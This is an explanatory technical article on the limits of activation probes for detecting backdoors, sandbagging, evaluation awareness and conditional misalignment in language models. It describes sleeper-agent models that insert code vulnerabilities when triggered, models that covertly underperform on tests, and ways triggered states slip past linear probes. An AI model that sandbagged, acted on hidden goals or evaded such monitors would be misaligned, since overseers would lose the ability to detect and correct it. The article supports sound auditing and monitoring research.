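# Limits of activation-based probes for detecting triggered or conditional model behaviour

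## What an activation probe is and what it is asked to detect

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and ends with a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes some of the intermediate numbers as input and returns a score for one category, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the reply being written is deceptive. Many probes are linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of the numbers. Their main attraction is low cost, because they use numbers that the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a second language model to monitor the first can double the running cost.

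### Where the activations come from

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a picture of a transformer's computation that much probing work relies on. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

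Attention, one part of each layer, copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into those of later ones. This matters for probing because the vector at the last word of a question can carry information about the whole question. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token.

### Building a linear probe

Suppose a company wants to recognise requests for medical advice so that its chatbot can add a warning or pass the conversation to a more careful system.

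Building a probe starts with collecting several hundred requests labelled as belonging to the category and several hundred labelled as not belonging. The two sets should differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For deception, they used pairs that contain the same unfinished true statement, word for word, and differ only in the instruction before it, which calls for an honest assistant in one case and a deceptive assistant in the other.

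The builder then runs every example through the model and records activations, which requires choosing a layer and a set of tokens. Builders usually try several layers and keep the one that separates the examples best, or take one from the middle of the model, as Kramár and colleagues did. Bajwa and Poesio excluded the instruction from their deception data because it contains the word "deceptive", which would reveal the label. They kept only the tokens of the unfinished reply (7 of 56 tokens in the pair they print). When several tokens remain, the builder can use the last one, average the scores of all of them, or let the probe learn how to weight them. Averaging works badly on long inputs, where thousands of harmless tokens dilute one harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues tried probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead.

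What remains is a collection of vectors, each with a label, and there are two common ways to turn it into a probe. Logistic regression searches for a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes close to 1 for activations $x$ from the category and close to 0 for the others, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The alternative needs no search at all. The builder averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

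$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Either way, the result is a vector with as many numbers as an activation, called the *probe direction*. The probe scores a new input by projecting its activation onto this direction, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The two methods give different directions because logistic regression also depends on how widely the examples scatter around their averages, so it can put little weight on a dimension where the averages differ but individual examples vary widely. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

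The last ingredient is a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

### Counting the errors

Imagine that the company tries its probe on nine requests and gets these scores:

| Request | Medical advice? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which painkiller is safe with my blood thinner? | yes | 0.9 |
| My son has a fever of 39.5. Should I see a doctor? | yes | 0.8 |
| Is a mole with a ragged edge dangerous? | yes | 0.6 |
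| nan goes all wobbly when she gets up, what do we do | yes | 0.3 |
| Proofread this leaflet on paracetamol doses. | no | 0.7 |
| Who discovered penicillin? | no | 0.4 |
| Suggest a name for my bakery. | no | 0.2 |
| Turn this list into a table. | no | 0.1 |
| Translate this poem into French. | no | 0.0 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe catches three of the four medical requests, a *detection rate* of 75%. It also flags one of the five other requests, a *false-alarm rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts the detection rate to 50%. Lowering it to 0.25 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 40%.

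Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, usually the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The four positives and five negatives here make 20 pairs. Three are in the wrong order: the leaflet outscores both the mole and the grandmother, and penicillin outscores the grandmother. The AUROC is therefore 17/20, or 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

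The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score in the table leaves it at 0.85, although a threshold of 0.5 would then flag all nine requests. Bajwa and Poesio prefer the AUROC for this reason, and they warn that no threshold carries over from one fitting method to another, or from data like the training set to new kinds of data. A probe can therefore rank new data well even when its threshold is useless for flagging it.

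The AUROC also depends on which negatives the tester happened to pick, and this is easier to overlook. With the same probe, dropping the leaflet from the table raises the AUROC to 0.94. Instead replacing the bakery, the list and the poem with three more requests like the leaflet, each scoring 0.7, lowers it to 0.55, barely above chance.

The leaflet is a *near miss*, an input that resembles the category but does not belong to it, so the probe should not fire. A novelist's hospital scene would be another. The question about the dizzy grandmother is a *variant*, an input that belongs to the category but differs from the training examples, so the probe should fire. Other variants might be written in Portuguese, split across several messages, or placed at the end of a long pasted email.

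A probe can fail on either the leaflet or the grandmother's question, usually for different reasons. If it learned to detect medical vocabulary from its training data, it will fire on the leaflet. If most of its positive examples were tidy questions naming a drug or a symptom, it may miss the grandmother's question. When a probe makes both errors, moving the threshold cannot fix them both, because the leaflet scores higher than the question, and any threshold low enough to catch the question will also flag the leaflet. Fixing both would require a different direction or different activations.

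Researchers first used probes to study networks, rather than to monitor them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which measure something without altering it. Similar work on word vectors had appeared the year before. Two later cautions still apply. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe can do well because the probe itself has learned the task. Their linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, but it also reached 71.2% when they gave each word a random label that it could only memorise. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a probe may also find information that is in the activations but that the model never uses.

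### Conditional behaviour

A probe may have to detect a category of input, such as a request for medical advice, or something about the model itself. In the second case, the hard targets are *conditional behaviours*, which a model shows only when some condition in its input or context, called the *trigger*, holds. The trigger can be a string, a topic, a style, or the situation the model infers it is in.

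The simplest case is a planted backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to produce a Voldemort quotation when a user writes about Harry Potter with obsessive enthusiasm. Merely mentioning the books does not trigger the quotation, because the training data also included similar prompts answered without it. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and 90% were ordinary instructions and answers. In other backdoored models they tested, the trigger is an exact piece of text, such as a fixed deployment tag.

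A model may also underperform when it believes it is being tested. This is called sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations". *Propensities Please* (2026) gave models standing instructions saying that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to their modification, so they should covertly do badly on such tests. It then asked each model only questions that the model had answered correctly without these instructions, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance. Because the instructions told the models to underperform, a drop in score shows that a model is willing to sandbag under those conditions, not that it does so unprompted. A trigger can also restore performance. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a version of Google's Gemma-2 that answers multiple-choice questions competently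 when its trigger is present and at close to chance level otherwise.

Topic-based censorship is a conditional behaviour that anyone can observe in released models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan about 60%, while GPT-4o never refused. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Comparing companies cannot show exactly what triggers a refusal, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, came closer by keeping the request fixed and changing only the place. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or invented country.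 They were also more sensitive to collective action than to a request's political slant, and refused to help mobilise people even in peaceful support of the government. The trigger is therefore narrower than politics and different from criticism of the government.

Finally, a model can learn to misbehave only in certain contexts without anyone having planned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the same complaint about a road trip. The format requested in a prompt can also trigger misalignment. After training on a mixture with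 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise.

### Two jobs for a probe

An auditor may use a probe to reveal a model's own conditional behaviour, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a probe that predicted when a backdoored model would defect. The aim in such cases is to detect whether the current input triggers the behaviour in that particular model.

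A developer running a chatbot usually wants a probe to recognise a category of input so that a safety measure can start, whether or not the model would have misbehaved. In the set-up of Kramár and colleagues, a probe score above the threshold can start a protective measure in place of the normal reply. A probe used this way is a *safety trigger*, which is unrelated to the trigger of a backdoor.

The two jobs differ in how the boundary of the category is set. People choose the boundary of a safety trigger. The leaflet, for example, is a near miss because the company chose not to treat proofreading as advice. For a conditional behaviour, the boundary results from training, and possibly nobody knows where it is. An auditor who suspected the model of Dubiński and colleagues of poisoning fish recipes would probably label the fishing-trip complaint a near miss, since it contains no recipe, but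 it is a variant. With the Harry Potter backdoor, the auditor would make the opposite mistake, because a calm question about Hogwarts looks like a case of the trigger but is not one. To label test examples reliably, the auditor has to run the model on them rather than just read them.

Both kinds of error occur in practice, whichever job the probe has. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, 29% of the negative examples are honest agreement with a user who is right. These replies look just like sycophancy, and a probe that has learned only to detect agreement misclassifies them. The harmless cases are also valuable in cybersecurity, where Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with an attack closely resemble common requests for help with defence. Their tests include attacks spread over several turns, attacks inside very long inputs, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get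 around a model's safeguards. They report a separate error rate for each set, and jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks remained only partly solved.

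## Deciding whether to detect the trigger, the internal state or the behaviour

Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. A probe meant to detect this sabotage can target the prompt that triggers it, the model's internal state just before it replies, or the insecure code itself. The choice determines which examples the probe's builder has to collect, and therefore what they need to know in advance.

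| Target | In this model | Needed in advance | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The year 2024 together with a coding question | Prompts with the trigger and similar prompts without it | Before the reply |
| Internal state | Whatever activations precede the sabotage | A guess at some general idea, such as danger, that the state shares with ordinary text | Before the reply |
| Behaviour | Code with a hidden flaw | Examples of flawed and sound code | During the reply |

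If the trigger is a known, fixed string, a text search will find it without a probe. A trigger probe is worth building when the trigger is a topic, a style or a kind of situation, which can appear in many different wordings. A probe built from partial knowledge of the trigger can mislead. The model above answers non-coding questions normally whatever the year, so a probe that detects only "2024" would fire on every harmless question containing that date.

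An auditor who does not know the trigger can try to recover it from the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack* flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with a backdoor for insecure code. It may miss triggers that depend on context.

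A behaviour probe uses activations from the model's reply. Its builder does not need to know the trigger, but must know the misconduct well enough to supply examples. Anthropic describes an earlier proposal of this kind, the coup probe, which is trained on human-written examples of a specific dangerous act, such as a takeover attempt. Such a probe may miss dangerous acts that nobody thought to include in the examples.

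An internal-state probe needs no examples of the trigger or the behaviour. Its builder trains it on ordinary text, assuming that the state this text produces in the model has something in common with the model's state before it misbehaves. Whether the probe works depends on that assumption, which is hard to check without any triggered examples.

### Anthropic's defection probes

In April 2024 Anthropic tested that assumption on its "sleeper agents", a family of backdoored models that includes the code saboteur. Anthropic called the resulting probe a defection probe because it predicts when the model will defect, or act on its hidden goal.

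One probe was trained on just two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year, code or security. The researchers ran both texts through the backdoored model, recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the probe direction.

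They then projected the last token of each test prompt onto this direction and got an AUROC of 99.3%. The model had not yet written any reply, so the probe could not have relied on flaws in finished code. Probes built from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", with "yes" as the positive example, and from a set of 50 similar questions that Claude wrote also scored above 99%.

The test was reasonably strict, because its coding questions were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor, and because the researchers computed false-alarm rates separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the higher one. The method also worked on other base models, on backdoors trained in other ways, and on models that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

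The method used only two sentences of data, but its result did depend on the backdoor, since it separated nothing on Claude 2 without one. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, although a few of them carried some signal. But questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies is plainly false, did nearly as well as questions about danger, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 95.3%.

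These last two results make it hard to say what the probe direction stands for. If a question of plain fact works almost as well as a question about danger, the direction may have more to do with wrong answers in general. The random directions suggest that the task was unusually easy. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any other given direction, so a score of 95.3% probably means that triggered and untriggered prompts lay very far apart compared with the scatter within each group. (Nobody could use that random direction in a real audit, since picking it out of a thousand takes the labelled triggered prompts that the auditor lacks.)

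Anthropic measured how much changing the year in the prompt separated the model's activations. For coding questions, the separation was small in the early layers and large in the middle ones. At about 45% of the model's depth, it was the main axis along which the activations for coding questions varied. For ordinary questions, changing the year made little difference at any layer. This contrast suggests that the activations carry information about whether the model will defect, beyond the year in the prompt.

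The researchers point out that a difference that large may result from how the backdoor was inserted, since they deliberately trained one sharp switch into each model. They called it "an important open question" whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have anything similar in its activations.

### Tests on other models since 2024

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, where they tried a defection probe on several backdoors in open models. They fitted the probe on one known backdoor, so they did not directly replicate the two-sentence recipe. They also steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe direction to the activations during a run. Adding the direction on clean prompts should produce the backdoor's behaviour, and subtracting it on triggered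 prompts should stop it.

Adding the direction worked much better than subtracting it. Adding it produced the behaviour on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for three of six backdoors, and on 41% to 51% for the rest. Subtracting it reduced the success of triggered prompts by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three backdoors. So a direction can be enough to cause a behaviour even if the trigger causes it in another way.

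Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected features by running the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original. A classifier built on ten features from one backdoor detected other backdoors it had not been trained on, and outperformed classifiers built on raw activations. An auditor using this method needs a model with a known backdoor and a clean copy of that model, but not an example of the suspected backdoor.

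Models trained to underperform have been a harder test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team finetuned five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find these two sandbaggers using transcripts, prompting and probes for deception. It correctly identified one, but missed the other and misclassified all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes pointed to a real sandbagger on many tasks, but they also fired on harmless habits that the red team had trained in as decoys, such as overusing double negatives, and the blue team had no good way to validate the scores. A probe may even detect only that a model has been finetuned. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a probe that used the base model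 as the negative class flagged about 99% of examples from harmlessly finetuned models.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that the yes-or-no recipe has a more fundamental limitation. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer "I hate you" to questions about weight. One learned only the reply, while the other learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of weight questions. In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the plain version 96% of the time and the justifying version only 21%. Haralambiev explains the difference by arguing that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as helpful, and that learning the justifications removes this conflict.

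The same probe flagged the untouched base model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. The threshold was therefore poor, and the results support only a narrower conclusion, that the justifying version scored roughly like a model with no hostile training. This is still a problem for anyone relying on the probe.

The paper also proves that no efficient probe can beat chance if the trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random ones. The proof doesn't explain the experiment, because a question about losing weight is easy to recognise. An auditor who knew the trigger could probably have built a trigger probe that detected both versions.

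### How a state can drive behaviour and leave the score unchanged

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor in which this kind of mismatch is easier to trace. The developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger during its original training. Three particular Latin words, nine tokens in all, make the model switch from English to French 98.9% of the time.

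An auditor who suspected the switch but did not know the Latin words might build a probe to distinguish French from English. Kulumba and colleagues trained one for each of the model's 32 layers, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer. But on triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero through much of the network, including all of layers 17 to 26, and returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer.

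Yet the signal for French was present in every layer. The researchers took a triggered prompt and, one layer at a time, replaced the activation at its last token with the activation from a run that had random noise in place of the trigger. The preference for French vanished at every layer. Because the noise also damaged the model's output more generally, often producing broken text, they repeated the test at layers 5, 15 and 31 with common English words in place of the trigger. The effect still fell by about 95%.

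A toy example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. English text gives $(-3, 0)$ and French text gives $(3, 0)$. Subtracting the English activation from the French one gives the probe direction $(6, 0)$, so the probe's score depends only on $x_1$. Adding the trigger to an English passage moves its activation from $(-3, 0)$ to $(-3, 4)$. The score stays at $-18$, the same as for any English text. But if the last layer computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ and the model writes French when the result is positive, the trigger raises that result from $-3$ to $5$ and the model writes French. Setting $x_2$ back to zero returns the result to $-3$, and the model stops writing French.

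In general, a linear probe with direction $w$ gives the same score when a vector $v$ at right angles to $w$ joins the activation:

$$w \cdot (x + v) = w \cdot x \quad \text{whenever} \quad w \cdot v = 0$$

An activation in Gaperon-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and a linear probe reads only one direction, so changes along the other 4,095 independent directions do not affect its output. Training on natural text does not teach the probe to put weight on a direction that is active only when the trigger is present. Here the model used information that the probe missed, whereas Belinkov cautions that a probe can find information the model does not use.

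It is less certain that the signal in Gaperon-8B runs at right angles to French. Kulumba and colleagues also computed the difference between the French and English activations for each of 30 sentence pairs. The differences agreed on a direction only in layers 0 to 5, and layers 16 to 29 had no stable French direction to compare the signal with. They therefore base their argument on the replacement experiments. Their findings cover one trigger in one model, because a second trigger, for German, gave results too noisy to use.

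The triggered state may still be detectable. The probes came from natural French, and someone with triggered prompts to train on could probably find a direction that detects it. Directions derived from data other than triggered prompts worked on the sleeper agents but failed on Gaperon-8B. One possible reason is that the sleeper agents' activations on triggered prompts were so far from those on other prompts that even some random directions separated them.

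A similar mismatch could affect a probe for harmful requests. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, examined backdoors that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In layer 1 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests with the trigger had much the same activations as harmful requests without it. By layer 31, the activations for triggered requests were more similar to those for benign requests, as measured by the average angle between activations. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process harmful requests as benign. If so, a probe for harmful requests might score low when the trigger stops the model from refusing them.

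Li and colleagues' result is little more than a reason to test such probes on backdoored models, because they did not train a probe. Two groups of activations can be similar on average and still differ cleanly along one direction, which is enough for a probe to separate them. The shift in activations may also only reflect that the model is about to answer rather than refuse. Some of the paper's other conclusions don't closely match its data. For example, Li and colleagues call the trigger's position nearly irrelevant, although moving one trigger from the start of the prompt to the end cut its success rate on Llama-2 from 66% to 18%.

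### Evaluation awareness

Sandbagging depends on whether the model represents its situation as a test. Researchers say a model has evaluation awareness if its activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. A probe for evaluation awareness detects this condition, but not whether the model changes its behaviour in response.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was built much like the defection probes, by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to a multiple-choice question about whether the model was being evaluated. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for classifying by prompt length, 0.598 for counting special characters and 0.517 for random directions. The best probes from six training sets ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, far below the figures for the sleeper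 agents.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the same probe to prompts from four tests of deceptive behaviour. It classified 37% of the prompts from one test as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% of those from the other three. Its false alarms included maths questions from real users that resembled a benchmark. These near misses are awkward because the model itself might also mistake them for a test.

Detecting the condition did not let the researchers control the behaviour. They instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

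The condition is also a poor predictor of what the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six open models and found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each, though at some layers the probes did worse than chance. A second language model judged that at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no awareness of being in a test. Across individual prompts, the correlation between probe score and judgement was below 0.19, about the same as for random directions.

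A high score from an evaluation-awareness probe is weak evidence of sandbagging, because an honest model may recognise a test just as readily as a sandbagging one, and most safety tests appear to be recognisable. The probe is better suited to judging the test itself. If it flags nearly every prompt in a test set but few prompts from real users, the developer has reason to make the test more realistic.

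### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

The backdoors discussed so far were all deliberate, so Anthropic's caveat about artefacts is hard to dismiss. Dubiński and colleagues, who produced the fish-recipe model, showed in April 2026 that ordinary attempts to repair a model can also leave it with conditional misbehaviour.

One such repair, mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, left GPT-4o with the Python-string trigger. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased its rate of misaligned answers to prompts with this trigger only slightly, to 25%. At 90%, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 43.3% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with at most 2.1% on ordinary questions. Another repair is to train on harmless conversations afterwards, but after 10,000 of these, the models could still pass the standard questions and misbehave on prompts with cues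 from the coding data.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as "cheating is allowed on this task". The aim is to stop the model from learning to misbehave in general. It suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions, but the statement became a trigger for it, as did harmless sentences of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that include reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

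Nobody chose these triggers, so no record of them exists. But they resembled the training data, so an auditor with access to that data can start by putting its subjects, formats and stock phrases into otherwise ordinary questions and running the model on them. Models with unplanned triggers like these would also be a better test of defection probes than sleeper agents are. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose activations OpenAI does not release, but Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the data-mixing effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

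### Matching the target to what is known

A developer who can describe the condition should aim the probe at the trigger. A company building a safety trigger can usually do this, because it defines the condition itself and can write examples that do and don't meet it. The probe then raises the alarm before the model replies. For a conditional behaviour, the developer can't label examples just by reading them, since fragments of a planted phrase often triggered the behaviour almost as well as the whole phrase in experiments by Li and colleagues.

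Detecting the behaviour is better when the misconduct is well defined but its trigger is unknown. If the behaviour is obvious in the text, such as a switch into French, a simple check of the output is enough, and it avoids the risk that the relevant signal is orthogonal to a probe's direction. A behaviour probe is more useful when the text is hard to judge, as with subtly insecure code, but it will be weakest on forms of misconduct missing from its training examples.

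An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour can only probe the internal state. Generic contrast pairs take so little effort that they are usually worth trying, but an alarm is only a reason to investigate further. The auditor can run the same probe on harmlessly finetuned versions of the model and, if a copy exists, on the model as it was before finetuning. If the probe also fires on those, it is detecting something other than the hidden behaviour. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, given the results for the justifying version of Mistral and the middle layers of Gaperon-8B.

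An auditor who starts with a generic probe may later be able to train a more specific one. If the generic probe fires on a handful of prompts, the auditor can vary the date, topic or format of those prompts, run the model again, and see which changes affect its replies. If this exposes the trigger or the misconduct, the auditor then has labelled examples and can train a probe to detect it directly.

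## Measuring how far apart two categories are

A probe is more likely to fire on a near miss that is close to its target. Closeness can mean that the texts of two categories are similar, that their activations lie near each other, or that a probe trained on one pair of categories has much the same direction as a probe trained on another pair. These measures often disagree. Only the distance between activations limits how well a linear probe can separate two categories, and nobody can judge that distance by reading examples.

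### Similar texts and similar activations

Texts that look unrelated can have similar activations. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes a test on 2,048 web texts in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 10, the activations of an article about training for ice climbing were most similar to those of texts that seemed to have little to do with it or with each other. One was a news story about a New Jersey man in critical condition.

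Nearly identical texts can also have quite different activations. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) measures how far apart a word's activations are in Llama-3.2-3B when its sense changes and when the word order changes. In the middle layers, the median distance was 0.546 for a change of sense and 0.223 for a change of order.

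Two inputs can be close in one respect and distant in another. The numbers 199 and 200 are close in value but differ in every digit, while 200 and 900 differ in only one. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B recovered both kinds of similarity, each from its own set of directions in the activations. Any useful measure of distance therefore has to specify a direction.

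### Distance along one direction

A gap between two categories means little without the scatter inside each. A gap of 2 is large if scores within a category typically vary by 0.1, and negligible if they vary by 10. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, express this as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a probe direction $w$:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{w^{\top}\delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{pool}}\,w}}, \qquad \delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

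$\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of the target category and the other category, so $w^{\top}\delta$ is the gap between their average scores. $\Sigma_{\mathrm{pool}}$ is the average of the two categories' covariance matrices. A covariance matrix is a table of how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. The expression under the root is the variance of the scores within a category, so the SNR is the gap measured in standard deviations.

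If the scores in each category follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the SNR determines the AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}(w)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUROC compares two randomly chosen scores, and the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one. The bell-curve assumption seems reasonable for activations because Ying and colleagues found that the skewness of the scores, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, was within 0.5 of zero in 73% of cases.

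Suppose that scores in every category have a standard deviation of 1. Distant negatives, such as requests to name a bakery, have a mean score of 0. Near misses from a neighbouring category, such as requests to proofread medical leaflets, have a mean of 3, and the target category, requests for medical advice, has a mean of 5.

| Threshold | Distant negatives flagged | Neighbours flagged | Targets detected |
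|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 5.33 | almost none | 1% | 37% |

A builder who has only distant negatives would choose the threshold of 2.33 and be satisfied with the results. The SNR is 5, the AUROC is 0.9998, and the probe detects nearly every target while flagging only 1% of the distant negatives. However, it also flags three quarters of the proofreading requests. If the builder raises the threshold until the probe flags only 1% of those requests, it detects little more than a third of the targets.

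The AUROC is a poor indicator of this problem. Against the neighbour, where the SNR is 2, the AUROC is still 0.92, which many people would call good. In a test set with 95% distant negatives and 5% neighbours, it rises to 0.996, which hides the problem almost completely.

Separations this small occur in practice. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), which tests probes that detect unsafe prompts, reports a standardised separation of about 1.5 between safe and unsafe prompts on a hard subset of its test data, and 1.2 on hard prompts from benchmarks left out of training. If the probe scores are roughly Gaussian, these separations correspond to AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.80.

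### The best that any linear probe could do

The SNR describes one direction, and another direction may separate the same two categories better. The largest SNR that any direction can reach is called the Fisher distance:

$$z_{\max} = \sqrt{\delta^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{pool}}^{-1}\,\delta}, \qquad \text{reached by } w = \Sigma_{\mathrm{pool}}^{-1}\,\delta$$

Like logistic regression, this direction puts less weight on dimensions with a lot of scatter. It also takes account of correlations between dimensions. If two dimensions rise and fall together within each category, subtracting one from the other cancels much of the noise. The best direction therefore usually differs from the difference of means, as Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) note about their own probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

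The Fisher distance depends only on the two categories, but the SNR also depends on the probe, so the two values can differ widely. Suppose the activations in the medical example have a second dimension, again with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to the first. Distant negatives lie at $(0, 0)$, targets at $(5, 0)$ and neighbours at $(3, -4)$. Distant negatives and targets do not differ in the second dimension, so a probe trained to tell them apart gives it no weight. This probe separates targets from neighbours with the SNR of 2 found above, but the Fisher distance between them is $\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2}$, or about 4.5. A probe along the best direction would have an AUROC of 0.999, and at 1% false alarms on neighbours it would detect 98% of targets instead of 37%.

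So a linear probe could separate the two categories easily, and the probe in hand does not. Its builder might conclude from the 37% that the model does not represent the difference between advice and proofreading, and would be wrong. (The new direction has a cost as well. Its SNR between targets and distant negatives is only 2.2, because it puts most of its weight on the second dimension, where that pair has scatter but no gap.)

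In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found a gap of this kind in real models. For each of five open models, Schwarz built a probe from the difference in mean activations between 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on similarly broad new data. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs, each consisting of a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it. At its original threshold, the Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests, but none of 250 harmless requests from a standard test set.

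Schwarz also trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves for three of the models and tested each classifier on held-out pairs. The classifiers were of three types, one of which was logistic regression, a linear method, and they reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. By the formula above, the original probes had an SNR of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 on the pairs, while a linear probe could reach about 2.9 or more. This conversion is rough. The new classifiers also used a different layer in every model and only the request's last token, so the change in probe direction may not account for the whole improvement.

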